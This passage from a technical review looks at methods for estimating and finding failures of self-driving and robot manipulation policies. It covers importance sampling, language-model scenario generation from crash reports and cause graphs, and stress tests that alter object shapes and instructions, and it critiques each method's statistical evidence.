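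Plain sampling on the same simulated highway provided a check on the estimate. It gave a crash rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per run over 234 million runs. With the trained traffic, the crash rate was 3.21 × 10⁻³, about 20,000 times higher, and after weighting it agreed with the plain result. To get a confidence interval of 30% either side of the estimate, plain sampling needed 190 million runs and the trained traffic needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. Across seven highway settings, the trained traffic reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of 940 to 2,300.

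This is good evidence that the weighting works, but the benchmark is imprecise. At that crash rate, 234 million runs contain only about 37 crashes, so the plain estimate has a standard error of about 16%. Feng and colleagues also report agreement for each of four crash types, which is weaker evidence because some types can only have had a few crashes.

Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving system Autoware, on a 4 km highway loop at the American Center for Mobility and on urban streets at Mcity, both in Michigan. The surrounding cars existed only in a traffic simulator, which sent their positions to the Lincoln as it drove. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on the highway and 117 at Mcity. Feng and colleagues estimate that plain testing would need 25 million and 21 million tests, so they claim the method can be 100,000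 times faster. Nobody could run that many track tests to check this comparison directly. The track tests also used a simplified traffic model, because the full one would still have required about 10,000 laps. The roughly 2,000-fold reduction in simulation is therefore better supported.

### Tests of newer driving systems

Several of the same researchers have since built the approach into a proposed third-party safety test, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). For each nearby car, the program multiplies the natural probability of each possible move by the estimated chance that the move would cause a crash, then adds the results. It then raises the probability that the car with the highest total makes its dangerous moves, while all the others drive normally.

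*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to a newer version of Autoware in a simulated copy of Mcity. It estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. The test also exposed a fault that made the car stop unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, and the developers then fixed it.

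This system crashes about once every 330 miles, so 33,000 plain simulated miles would contain about 100 crashes, enough to estimate the rate without importance sampling. Importance sampling saves the most work on very safe systems, but plain sampling can't be used to check its estimates for those systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives an example from a commercial trucking system, where adaptive stress testing and a generative model trained to produce failures both found failures but plain sampling found none. Those failures are useful to the developer, but plain sampling gave no failure rate to compare with a weighted estimate.

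### Failures that the proposal misses

Suppose a policy crashes on 1 trip in 100,000, with 60% of the crashes caused by tight cut-ins and 40% by wrong-way drivers. If the proposal distribution q generates only cut-ins, and half the runs end in a crash, then 10,000 runs give an estimate of 0.6 in 100,000, with a standard error of 1% of that estimate. The true rate is 67% higher. More runs would shrink the standard error but leave the estimate too low, because the standard error measures only the variation among the failures that q produced.

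The estimate can be just as misleading if q includes the wrong-way crashes but draws them too rarely. Suppose they make up 1 in 10,000 runs. Each such crash then has a weight of 0.04, thousands of times that of a typical cut-in crash. A study of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing none, and the estimate is then again about 0.6 in 100,000. If the study contains one, the estimate jumps to 4.6 in 100,000. The method is still unbiased because the estimates average out to the right answer over many studies, but almost every individual estimate is wrong. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to harmful outputs from language models, calls this problem under-coverage. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) warns that underestimates caused by rarity are extremely hard to detect.

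Learned proposals tend to miss some kinds of failure because they learn from the failures they've already found. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tested the cross-entropy method on an artificial problem with three separate failure regions. With thin-tailed distributions, the method often missed the third region and gave biased estimates. Heavier-tailed distributions, which occasionally sample far from the known failures, reduced the problem. The Michigan formula has a related weakness. It uses a model of human driving to estimate which moves would cause a crash, so it doesn't make a situation more frequent if humans handle it easily and only the policy under test fails.

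A common precaution is to draw some of the runs, say 10%, directly from p, so that no weight can exceed 10. Such a limit makes it possible to prove error bounds for a finite number of runs, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops such a bound. But the precaution doesn't find the missing crashes any sooner. If the learned part of the proposal never produces a wrong-way driver, a wrong-way crash will turn up about once in 2.5 million runs. If one appeared in a study of 1,000 runs, its weight of 10 would raise the estimate to about 1 in 100.

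### Errors in the exposure distribution

Every weight contains p(x), so an error in p causes an error in the estimated failure rate that more simulation cannot correct. For example, if p assumes that tight cut-ins happen once in 100,000 but they actually happen once in 30,000, the estimated rate of crashes they cause will be 3.3 times too low.

Data on p are scarcest in the tail, where most of the failures are. For a separate set of cut-in tests, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public driving dataset. A one-in-100,000 cut-in would probably not appear in it, so its estimated probability would depend on the curve fitted to the others. Different curves can give very different estimates, even if they look similar and have the same mean and standard deviation. For example, if a bell curve puts 1 case in 100,000 beyond some threshold in its upper tail, the matching logistic curve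 puts about 44 there.

Interactions between drivers are another source of error. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives the example of one car circulating in a roundabout while another is about to enter. If the simulated distances between such cars differ from the real ones, the simulation can underestimate the crash rate, even when each car appears to drive normally.

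Liu and colleagues try to simulate rare events accurately by modelling human error. At each step, every simulated driver has a small chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a short time. They based the errors on studies of crash causes, which attribute 41% of crashes to recognition errors, such as not noticing a car, and 33% to bad decisions. They then adjusted the probability of each error until the simulated mix of crash types was close to the real one. The calculation assumes that the number of crashes an error causes is proportional to its frequency. This holds only for small changes, so they kept each new probability between half and double the previous one, reran the simulation and repeated the adjustment.

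The simulated human crash rate was 2.93 per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records. Some of this agreement comes from tuning the model to crash statistics. The comparison also tests only how often simulated humans crash into one another. A policy may be vulnerable to behavior that rarely causes crashes between humans, such as a driver edging forward at a junction, and a total crash count can't show whether that behavior is as frequent in the model as on real roads.

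### Unstable weights in long scenarios

The weight of a run is the product of p/q over all its random choices, and a long run contains many. Suppose the proposal changes the probability of a yes-or-no choice from 50% to 60%, and the simulator repeats that choice every tenth of a second. After 10 seconds, the weights vary so much that 1,000 runs have an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², of about 17, meaning they carry roughly as much information as 17 equally weighted runs. For a 30-second scenario, the tester would need about 200,000 runs to match the information in one plain run.

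*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes the variance as growing roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions, although a well-designed proposal can reduce it. This is why Feng and colleagues changed the behaviour of only one car at a time, and only at critical moments. Everywhere else q equals p, so the ratio is 1 and doesn't affect the product. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) instead models failures using a few combinations of the original variables.

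The practitioners in *From Research to Practice* named high-dimensional scenario spaces as a key limitation of these techniques. Removing parameters reduces the dimension, but the tests then miss any failure that depends on the removed parameters.

### Why the method is hard to apply to manipulation

Driving researchers can build p from traffic recordings and compare the result with crash records. Manipulation researchers have no agreed distribution of household or workplace scenes. They lack accepted figures for how often a mug is wet, a drawer is overfull or someone reaches under a robot arm, and these rates would differ between a family kitchen and a warehouse.

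Researchers usually specify ranges instead. *ROBOGATE* (2026) tests pick-and-place policies over eight parameters, including friction from 0.05 to 1.2, object mass from 50 grams to 2 kilograms and up to five obstacles. These ranges are reasonable for finding failures, but they don't show how common each value is. Suppose a policy fails whenever friction is below 0.1. If the tester draws friction evenly across the range, the failure rate is 4%. If the tester draws it evenly on a logarithmic scale, which is also common, the rate is 22%. Neither figure measures how often the policy would fail in a real kitchen.

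In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) estimated importance-weighted failure rates for a real robot arm. A vision-language-action model controlled the arm, which had to pick up a banana and put it on a plate. They trained a small network on 99 trials to predict which object positions were risky, and used its scores to choose test scenes. From 50 physical trials, they estimated a failure rate of 11.2% for the original policy, with a 95% interval of 6.2% to 16.7%. For an improved version, the estimate was 3.7%, with an interval of 1.3% to 6.6%.

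The effective sample size was only 12.4, but the interval for the original policy is still narrower than the roughly 2% to 20% that 50 plain trials would give. However, He and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling the recorded trials, so it doesn't reflect the risk that a heavily weighted scene could cause a failure but didn't during the test. They also warn that a pool of candidate scenes may not match the robot's working conditions. The 3.7% is therefore a failure rate for one task over a chosen set of object positions.

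Most manipulation policies today fail at ordinary tasks often enough that rarity is not the main obstacle to estimating their failure rates. He et al. counted failures directly and found that their original policy for two simulated arm tasks failed in 5.8% of runs. At that rate, about 1,600 plain runs give a relative standard error of 10%. Importance sampling becomes necessary for rare injuries, such as those caused by a robot lowering a pan onto a hand. The missing exposure data also matter most for these injuries.

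Even before anyone collects those data, testers can record the parameters and the value of q for every run. A later user can then substitute a different p and recalculate the failure rate without rerunning the simulations. A warehouse where hands enter the workspace once in 1,000 picks and a kitchen where they enter once in 50 could use the same runs, provided that the proposal covered the situations that arise in both.

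## Generating scenarios from language and cause-and-effect graphs

Search and importance sampling both vary parameters that someone has already listed. If nobody listed a parked car's door, neither method will generate a scenario in which one opens. A language model can add to the list. For example, if a tester asks why a car might stop abruptly, the model can generate causes such as an ambulance, a police checkpoint or a box falling off a truck. These suggestions help testers find failures, but they do not include how often each event occurs, which is needed to estimate a failure rate. They must also be converted from sentences into the coordinates and speeds that a simulator needs.

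### From a sentence to a running simulation

Most systems of this kind work in four stages:

1. A language model writes or receives a description, such as "a slower car moves into the ego vehicle's lane just ahead".
2. The model converts the description into a structured program that lists the road, the actors, their starting positions and what triggers each action.
3. A simulator, usually CARLA, runs the program.
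4. A check decides whether to keep the result.

Two formats are common for the program. OpenSCENARIO is an industry standard that stores a scenario as an XML file, which many simulators can read. Scenic is a programming language that lets a tester give a range instead of a single value. A Scenic program for the cut-in might place the other car anywhere from 5 to 50 metres ahead, so each run would use a different gap.

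The final check may test whether the file parses, whether the simulation runs, whether the events match the description, or whether a competent driver could avoid the crash. Software can confirm the first two, but the other two usually need a person or a driver model. A system can therefore have a high success rate and still produce scenarios that are wrong or useless.

Generated code often fails to run because language models call functions that the simulator's software does not have. To avoid this, ChatScene (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024) retrieves existing pieces of Scenic code that match the description. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of retrieval in *SG-CADVLM*, which looks up documentation and code examples. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, retrieval cut the share of files with syntax errors from 33.9% to 20.8% and raised the share of scenarios that ran without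 manual repair from 51.4% to 77.5%. With a Llama model, which made fewer errors to begin with, that second share rose from 73.4% to 82.6%.

### Crash reports as the starting text

A language model may generate scenarios that never happen on real roads. Starting from crash reports reduces that risk, because each scenario then resembles a real crash.

In *Txt2Sce*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025) collected 387 reports of crashes involving self-driving cars from California's Department of Motor Vehicles. They removed rear-end collisions, which left 180 reports, then grouped similar reports and dropped the simplest, which left 33. The language model DeepSeek answered a fixed set of questions about each report to identify the other road users and obstacles, assign each road user one of seven positions relative to the self-driving car, and describe its behavior as a sequence of standard actions,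 such as turning or slowing down. A separate program found a suitable road on a map and placed the vehicles, and DeepSeek filled in the rest of an OpenSCENARIO template.

Three of the researchers checked DeepSeek's answers and corrected the errors by hand. DeepSeek had identified the number and type of road users correctly about 97% of the time, the sequence of actions 90.2% and the positions 87.8%. After the corrections, all 33 scenarios ran in CARLA, and 31 matched the reports. In the other two, the road users acted at the wrong moment.

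Crash reports leave out many details, and the program fills the gaps with defaults. A car with no stated speed travels at 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h. The reconstruction may therefore have the right vehicles and turns but a much milder conflict than the original crash.

Ji and colleagues next varied the weather, speeds, vehicle types and obstacles to produce 4,373 scenarios. They arranged these in trees, in which each scenario adds one element to its parent. If the policy passes the parent but fails the child, the added element is probably the cause. They ran 1,832 of the scenarios on Autoware and recorded 1,788 unexpected behaviours. Almost two-thirds of these were jerky or uncomfortable driving, and 179 were collisions. Scenarios with two other road users were about half as numerous as those with one but accounted for 62.5% of the collisions, so they were roughly three times as likely to end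 in a collision.

The comparisons also revealed specific faults. On slippery roads, Autoware sometimes failed to start because its controller combined strong throttle with a large steering angle, which made the front wheels slip. A fault that engineers can trace to the code is useful regardless of how the scenario was generated. The broader claims about how well the method works rest on its developers' own tests, and Zhou and colleagues note that these claims still need independent validation.

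Zhao and colleagues gave a language model 109 NHTSA crash reports along with the accident diagrams. Their system generates the road first and then the vehicles' movements. It has to overcome a common problem with language models: patterns from the training data can override the prompt. For example, a model may draw a typical four-lane road even when the report describes two lanes.

Their remedy is context-aware decoding. A language model produces its output one small unit of text, called a token, at a time. For each token, the program calculates one set of probabilities with the crash report in the prompt and another without it. It then favours tokens that the report makes more likely:

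score = p(with report) × [p(with report) / p(without report)]^α

The program rescales the scores so that they add up to 1, and α controls the strength of the correction. Suppose the model gives "two" lanes a probability of 20% and "four" lanes 80% without the report, and gives each 50% with it. Setting α to 0.7, the value Zhao and colleagues used, raises "two" to about 73%.

The diagrams and the decoding method together reduced the Qwen model's error in the number of intersections from 20.2% to 6.4%, but reduced its error in the number of lanes only from 33.0% to 23.9%. That is still high for crashes that depend on which vehicle was in which lane. The method also needs the model's raw token scores, which commercial services such as ChatGPT and Claude typically do not provide.

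Zhao and colleagues rated 88.1% of their scenarios as critical or high-risk, compared with 31.2% for OmniTester, an earlier language-model system. This is weak evidence for the decoding method, because they attribute the difference to the file format. Their system controls each vehicle through OpenSCENARIO, while OmniTester uses route files for a traffic simulator. Their time-to-collision formula also divides distance by relative speed without checking that the vehicles are approaching each other. Two cars that have just passed safely in opposite directions, 5 metres apart and each travelling at 15 m/s, would have a time-to-collision of 0.17 seconds. OmniTester's average was 0.31 seconds, although more than two-thirds of its scenarios were rated moderate or low risk.

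They also tested the system on incomplete and contradictory reports. It produced a working scenario for 79.8% of complete reports, 66.1% of reports without any numbers, 38.5% when the text and diagram contradicted each other, and 4.6% when the report stated little more than that a collision had occurred. In some failures, the model output an explanation of what was missing instead of a scenario. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a safety feature, and for reconstructing a real crash it is better than inventing the details. But the success rate counts both refusals and broken files as failures, so it does not show how often the model refused. The speeds in scenarios generated from reports without numbers must have come from somewhere other than the reports.

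### Using traffic to make a threat harder

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model with the kind of adversarial optimization described earlier for search. Its system, SCENGE, starts from a description of a harmless situation, such as the ego vehicle driving past a corner. It retrieves relevant entries from a library of 27 traffic regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 types of pre-crash situation. The language model then proposes one road user who breaks a rule, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck. A fixed Scenic template turns the pedestrian's position and behaviour into code.

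CARLA adds ten ordinary vehicles to the scene and records their paths. SCENGE picks the four vehicles whose paths matter most to the ego vehicle and the pedestrian, and changes part of each path in small steps. The changes move the vehicles closer to the ego vehicle and into its line of sight to the pedestrian, while a penalty discourages abrupt motion. One vehicle may block the next lane while another hides the pedestrian. The altered paths are fixed during the test, so these vehicles do not react if the policy brakes earlier than expected.

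Liu and colleagues tested SCENGE in SafeBench, a CARLA-based benchmark that runs generated scenarios against driving policies and records how often they crash. On average, three policies trained by reinforcement learning crashed in 82.0% of the 800 generated scenarios, which covered eight traffic situations. Liu and colleagues report an improvement of 31.96%, which is the difference in percentage points between SCENGE and the average of five other methods. ChatScene, the best of the five, reached 75.1%, which is 6.9 points below SCENGE, but it was slightly ahead in two of the eight situations.

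These high rates also reflect the weakness of the policies. LMDrive, the language-model-based policy from the merging tests in the search section, performed much better. Its driving score fell from 87.7 in harmless scenes to 83.7 with the rule-breaking road user, and to 80.4 when the traffic was also altered. The extra effect of the traffic is uncertain because the reported variation was between 2.4 and 5.5 points.

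Some evidence suggests that the crashes were avoidable. After Liu and colleagues trained one of the reinforcement-learning policies on SCENGE's scenarios, it crashed in only 3.1% of scenes on routes it had not seen. If those scenes were as hard as the originals, a better policy could have avoided most of the original crashes. Thirty licensed drivers watched videos of the scenarios and rated them 4.8 out of 5 for plausibility. Liu and colleagues then staged two of the situations on a closed road, 15 times each. The test car reacted too late to the pedestrian in 11 of 15 runs and failed to steer clear of a scooter during a left turn in 9 of 15. So these situations are hard outside the simulator too, although 15 runs give only a rough failure rate.

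### ReGen: working backwards from a behaviour

*ReGen* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a vehicle's behaviour and uses a language model to suggest what could have caused it, which reverses the usual order. A car has only a few basic behaviours, but each can have many causes. A tester who knows that a policy stops for a red light can use ReGen to check whether it also stops for a pedestrian or an ambulance. It also saves computation, because the same recorded or programmed manoeuvre can be reused in many scenes.

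ReGen stores each scenario as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. This is how it builds one for "the ego vehicle stopped abruptly":

1. **Propose causes.** The language model, GPT-4o, lists possible events, including a jaywalker, an animal on the road, debris and an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. The tester can add others, such as a fallen tree.
2. **Keep the plausible ones.** The model compares the candidates and rejects any that could not have caused the stop. In one example it rejects "a jaywalker in another city". It can then look for the cause of each remaining event, and so on until the tester stops it.
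3. **Add entities.** For the emergency vehicle, the model chooses an ambulance from the simulator's list of assets, which also includes a bicycle and a sedan. The fallen tree passed the previous step but drops out here because the list has no tree.
4. **Add properties.** The model switches the siren on and starts the ambulance behind the ego vehicle, in the lane to its right.

The result is a short chain:

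ego vehicle stops abruptly ← emergency vehicle approaches from behind ← ambulance ← siren on; starts behind, in the right lane; drives straight

ReGen then converts the chain into a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The ambulance approaches while the ego vehicle drives steadily, the ambulance comes close, the ego vehicle brakes and then stops, and the ambulance passes. Each state has a test in code. The test for "approaching", for example, checks that the ambulance is behind the ego vehicle and moving.

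Finally, a constraint solver looks for positions and speeds that allow all the states to occur in order. Here it starts the ambulance at x = −25 metres, sends it to x = 80 in the same lane and sets its speed to 40. ReGen accepts the simulation only if it reaches the required final state. The solver finds values that work, not necessarily the most dangerous ones, so a search method could then vary them. The tester can also edit the graph, for example to break the brake lights of the car ahead or jam the GPS signal.

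Nguyen and colleagues report that 80% of their driving scenarios succeeded, but their detailed list marks only 23 of 30 (77%) as feasible. Both figures exclude ideas that never reached the solver, such as the fallen tree. Most failures came from state machines that were too strict. In one scenario, a box fell from a truck and the ego vehicle stopped as intended, but the state machine also required the truck to leave the scene at exactly that moment. Several ambulance scenarios failed because the simulated ambulance accelerated too slowly to overtake. The scenario in which the ego vehicle changes lanes to avoid a wrong-way driver is also listed as infeasible.

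The language model was least accurate at choosing locations. In the driving tests, its choices were 98% accurate for causes, 91% for entities and 81% for properties, and most of the property errors concerned where vehicles should end up. The results from crash reports were similar, as DeepSeek was least accurate on positions and the system of Zhao and colleagues had difficulty with lanes. A solver cannot correct such errors because it calculates exact coordinates for whichever lane the model has chosen.

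It is also hard to decide what counts as a correct response. Nguyen and colleagues showed images from 30 ReGen runs to language models that accept images and asked what the ego vehicle should do. GPT-4o chose the intended action 63% of the time, compared with 87% and 90% on two existing datasets. The models often recommended braking when the intended action was a lane change around debris or a slow vehicle. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as poor reasoning, and sometimes it may be, but stopping for debris can also be justified, especially if another car occupies the next lane. A safety test built on ReGen should therefore check for collisions and other hazards, not just for the behaviour that the graph started from.

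### Variety in words and crashes in simulation

Nguyen and colleagues measured diversity with two scores based on text. Embedding diversity converts each scenario's description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far apart the lists are. Self-BLEU diversity measures how rarely the descriptions repeat the same sequences of words. For both scores, higher means more variety.

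| Source of driving scenarios | Embedding diversity | Self-BLEU diversity |
|---|---|---|
| ReGen | 0.2268 | 0.7377 |
| Plain language model, temperature 1 | 0.1767 | 0.7814 |
| Plain language model, temperature 0 | 0.1493 | 0.4143 |
| NHTSA crash types | 0.1381 | 0.4350 |
| ChatScene | 0.1214 | 0.2945 |

Temperature controls how much randomness the model uses when it picks words. Nguyen and colleagues claim that ReGen beat every baseline on both scores, but the plain model at temperature 1 did better on Self-BLEU. Its score varied by about 0.06 between samples, so the two are roughly level. ReGen runs at temperature 0 and did far better than the plain model at that setting, which is good evidence that building a graph adds variety. ReGen's large lead over ChatScene is harder to interpret because ChatScene produces mainly dangerous situations, while ReGen also produces ordinary ones, such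 as stopping to pick up a passenger.

Text scores can also miss the differences that matter in a test. "A van cuts in" and "a late courier swerves across" use different words, but the simulator might run them identically. In the cut-in from the search section, reducing the gap from 12 metres to 6 changes only one number in the description. But to stop in time, a driver who reacts in half a second would then have to brake at 9.8 m/s² instead of 2.9, and an ordinary car cannot brake that hard. Comparing the simulated trajectories, or counting the distinct faults they expose, would measure a test set's variety better.

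For the crash test, Nguyen and colleagues gave the other road users the same adversarial behaviours as ChatScene and changed only the surrounding context. They also used SafeBench. Because Liu and colleagues tested ChatScene there too, the two sets of collision rates can stand side by side:

| Situation | ReGen | ChatScene, tested by Nguyen and colleagues | ChatScene, tested by Liu and colleagues | SCENGE |
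|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight obstacle | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Turning obstacle | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Lane changing | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Vehicle passing | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

ReGen has a clear lead over ChatScene only for turning obstacles. For vehicle passing, it had the lowest rate of the six methods Nguyen and colleagues compared, and two older methods reached 0.87. ChatScene's results also differ greatly between the two studies. Its lane-changing rate is 0.95 in one and 0.66 in the other, a far larger gap than the one-point difference between ReGen and ChatScene. Details of the set-up, such as the policies and routes, can evidently affect the rates more than the choice of generator does.

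The test also did not cover ReGen's whole process. SafeBench needs Scenic files, which ReGen does not produce, so Nguyen and colleagues converted the scenarios by hand. They inspected the scenes to make sure no road user started so close that a crash was inevitable. This check rules out the worst cases, but it does not show that a competent driver could have avoided the remaining crashes or that the situations occur on real roads. A collision rate of 0.96 shows that the scenarios were hard for the tested policies, but scenarios with unavoidable crashes would also produce a high rate, of 1.00.

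### Turning on a faucet

ReGen's manipulation version uses the PyBullet simulator and ten tasks from RoboGen, an earlier system that generates robot tasks. Each task comes with a reward function, which scores the robot's progress as it learns the movement. ReGen keeps the reward function and changes the reason for doing the task. When the behaviour is "turn on the faucet", the language model proposes purposes such as filling a water bottle, rinsing a dish, watering a plant or thawing frozen vegetables. A graph for the first of these might look like this:

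robot turns on the faucet ← robot fills a water bottle ← water bottle ← stands still; under the spout

The state machine is much simpler than the one for the ambulance. The bottle has to be under the spout at the start, and the faucet has to be on at the end. The solver finds coordinates for the bottle, and the robot uses the faucet movement it has already learned. Because the reward function stays the same, the robot would get the full reward for turning on the faucet even if the bottle was in the wrong place and the water missed it.

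Nguyen and colleagues generated five versions of each task and report a success rate of 78%, which left 38 environments. But 38 out of 50 is 76%, and their detailed list of twelve behaviours marks only 34 of 50 scenarios as feasible. All eight water-flow scenarios worked. The embedding diversity was 0.6560, compared with 0.5536 for the same ten RoboGen tasks without ReGen. This score is also computed from text, so it can treat closing a window to keep out a smell and closing it to block construction noise as different scenarios, even though the arm movement is the same and at most a few nearby objects differ.

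The simulation leaves out much of what the descriptions promise:

- **Articulated objects.** ReGen could not put things inside furniture that opens. All four scenarios with a table door failed, as did all three with a drawer.
- **Moving creatures.** Everything except the robot stands still. When the robot opens the door to let in a pet, the pet waits outside and never walks through.
- **Temperature.** The frozen vegetables sit under the faucet but cannot thaw.

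Many dangerous cases depend on the missing features. For example, a language model could easily propose a scenario in which a child reaches under the faucet just as the robot turns on scalding water, but this version of ReGen could not simulate the reaching hand or the heat. All the corner cases in ReGen's collision tests come from driving.

Recent surveys suggest how common such problems are in driving. Song and colleagues identified 27 limitations across 91 studies of generative AI for testing driving systems. Frequent ones were poor outputs, heavy computing requirements and difficulty with specialized tasks. Another was weak performance on situations that are scarce in the training data, which is a serious drawback in a tool for finding rare events. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 31 studies and found no standard way to measure the quality of a scenario. Both surveys cover only driving, so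 they don't show how many manipulation generators leave out moving people, heat or working drawers. ReGen's gaps come mostly from the simulator and its assets, and a better language model would not fix them.

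## Altering objects, scenes and instructions to make manipulation policies fail

Driving tests can treat almost any contact as a failure, but a robot arm has to touch things to do its job. A grasp can fail because of friction or a few millimetres' difference in an object's shape, so the simulator has to model contact accurately. Testers can use traffic rules to judge what a car should have done, but manipulation has no equivalent. Users can ask for almost anything, and the same movement can be harmless or dangerous depending on the object, as when a robot hands a child a cup of hot coffee instead of cold water.

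Manipulation policies can fail in three ways, and each needs a different check:

| Kind of failure | Example | What the test has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Task failure | The arm drops a cup it should have put on a shelf. | Whether the arm reached the goal |
| Physical harm | The arm strikes a person's hand. | Contact, force and damage |
| Breaking a commonsense rule | The arm closes a laptop with scissors on the keyboard. | What the objects are and what happens when they are combined |

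One run can include more than one of these, but none implies the others. An arm that drops a plastic cup may harm nobody. If the user asked for a closed laptop, the arm in the last example completed its task, so a test that records only task success would count the run as a full success.

### Small changes to familiar tasks

Most manipulation benchmarks measure only task failure. One of the most widely used is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for very slight changes in where the objects start. A policy can therefore score well by memorizing movements.

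To check for this, they changed the objects' appearance, the starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the background. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, three well-known vision-language-action models, succeed more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks. Their success rates fell to nearly zero in most tests with new positions or slightly different tasks. The largest exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks after the objects were moved.

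In one failure, the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, and the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on empty air. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx". A policy like this can pass a test with reworded instructions because it ignores the instruction.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 22 kinds of change at three strengths. Each run changed only one thing and was compared with an unchanged run of the same task. Across seven policies and 93,800 runs, success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Blocking part of the camera's view reduced success the most, to about a third of the normal rate on average. Adding competing text to the instruction almost eliminated success for two policies, even at the mildest strength, while the other five kept more than half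 of theirs. So some policies do respond to the instruction's wording, but competing text can mislead them.

Adding an object to the scene reduced success the least on average, with policies keeping 78% of their normal success. But Chen and colleagues measured only whether the arm completed its task, so a run would count as a success even if the arm knocked over the added object, such as a wine bottle, along the way.

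### Geometric Red-Teaming: finding shapes that a policy cannot handle

A benchmark applies the same changes to every policy. Red teaming means deliberately looking for situations that make a particular system fail. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, apply it to the shapes of objects. Their program starts with an object that the policy handles well, such as a mustard bottle, and looks for a similar shape that it cannot handle:

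1. **Choose the points.** The program represents the bottle's surface as a mesh of small triangles. It marks some corners as handle points, which will move, and others as anchor points, which will stay still. A vision-language model looks at the bottle from several angles and suggests handle points that should give a plausible shape and make the policy fail. A person can also choose them.
2. **Deform the object.** The program moves the handle points and bends the rest of the surface smoothly to follow. The tester can limit how far the handle points move on average.
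3. **Simulate.** The policy tries the task many times with the new shape, starting from different positions. For grasping, each object gets 64 attempts.
4. **Keep the worst shapes.** The program copies the shapes with the lowest success rates, moves a random selection of their handle points and repeats the process for about ten rounds.

In the second step, each triangle has a matrix J that describes how it should stretch and turn. The program finds the corner positions V that minimize:

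‖LV − ∇ᵀAJ‖² + λ‖KV − T‖²

The first term is small when the triangles deform as J specifies. The second is small when the anchor points, selected by K, stay at their fixed positions T. L, ∇ and A describe the geometry of the original mesh, and λ sets how strictly the anchors hold. The program then adjusts J until the handle points reach their targets. The whole surface moves together, so the result is a slightly squeezed bottle instead of one with a spike.

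Goel and colleagues tested policies for grasping 22 household objects, opening a drawer and inserting a USB plug. One insertion policy used the measured positions of the robot and plug, while the other also used a 3D scan of the plug's surface. The table shows the share of its original success rate that each policy lost. For example, a 76% loss would take a policy from 90% success to about 22%.

| Task | Model chose the handle points | Person chose the handle points | With limited movement |
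|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 76.3% | 63.4% | 58.3% |
| Opening a drawer | 61.9% | 98.9% | 44.7% |
| Inserting a plug (positions only) | 67.4% | 74.0% | 60.9% |
| Inserting a plug (with 3D scan) | 77.7% | 71.7% | 43.4% |

They call a loss of more than 50% catastrophic. All the unrestricted searches reached that level, but two of the four searches with limited movement did not. The grasping policy was also fragile enough that random deformations, with handle points chosen by a simple rule, reduced its success by 63.3% even without a search.

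A search like this could find shapes that cause failures only because of errors in the simulator's contact physics. To check, Goel and colleagues 3D-printed two of the plugs and tried each 40 times with a real arm. For each plug, they also trained the policy further in simulation on that plug and the original, then tested the resulting policy on the real arm.

| Plug | Simulation, before | Simulation, after | Real arm, before | Real arm, after |
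|---|---|---|---|---|
| First altered plug | 25.0% | 87.8% | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Second altered plug | 45.0% | 93.8% | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Original plug, after training on the first | 96% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| Original plug, after training on the second | 96% | 96.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |

The simulated and real results are close, given a standard error of up to 8 points with 40 trials. Real grasping success also fell, from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver. This is good evidence of transfer, but it covers only four printed shapes. Goel and colleagues warn that other tasks and objects may not transfer as well.

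The extra training also shows that the altered plugs could be inserted. There is no such evidence for the altered bottle and screwdriver, because nobody retrained the grasping policy. The training may have reduced performance on the original plug. Goel and colleagues say it preserved that performance, but the first retrained policy scored 8.5 points lower in simulation. They tested each retrained policy only on the altered plug it had trained on, so we don't know how well it would handle other unfamiliar plugs.

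The program finds shapes that make the policy fail but does not identify the cause. An engineer still has to work out whether, for example, the gripper slipped or started from a bad angle.

### Predictive Red Teaming: estimating failures from edited images

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) edits photographs from the robot's own cameras instead of simulating its workspace, because an accurate simulation can take months to build. The goal is to predict, without running the robot under changed conditions, how much a change such as a higher table or a person standing nearby will reduce its success rate.

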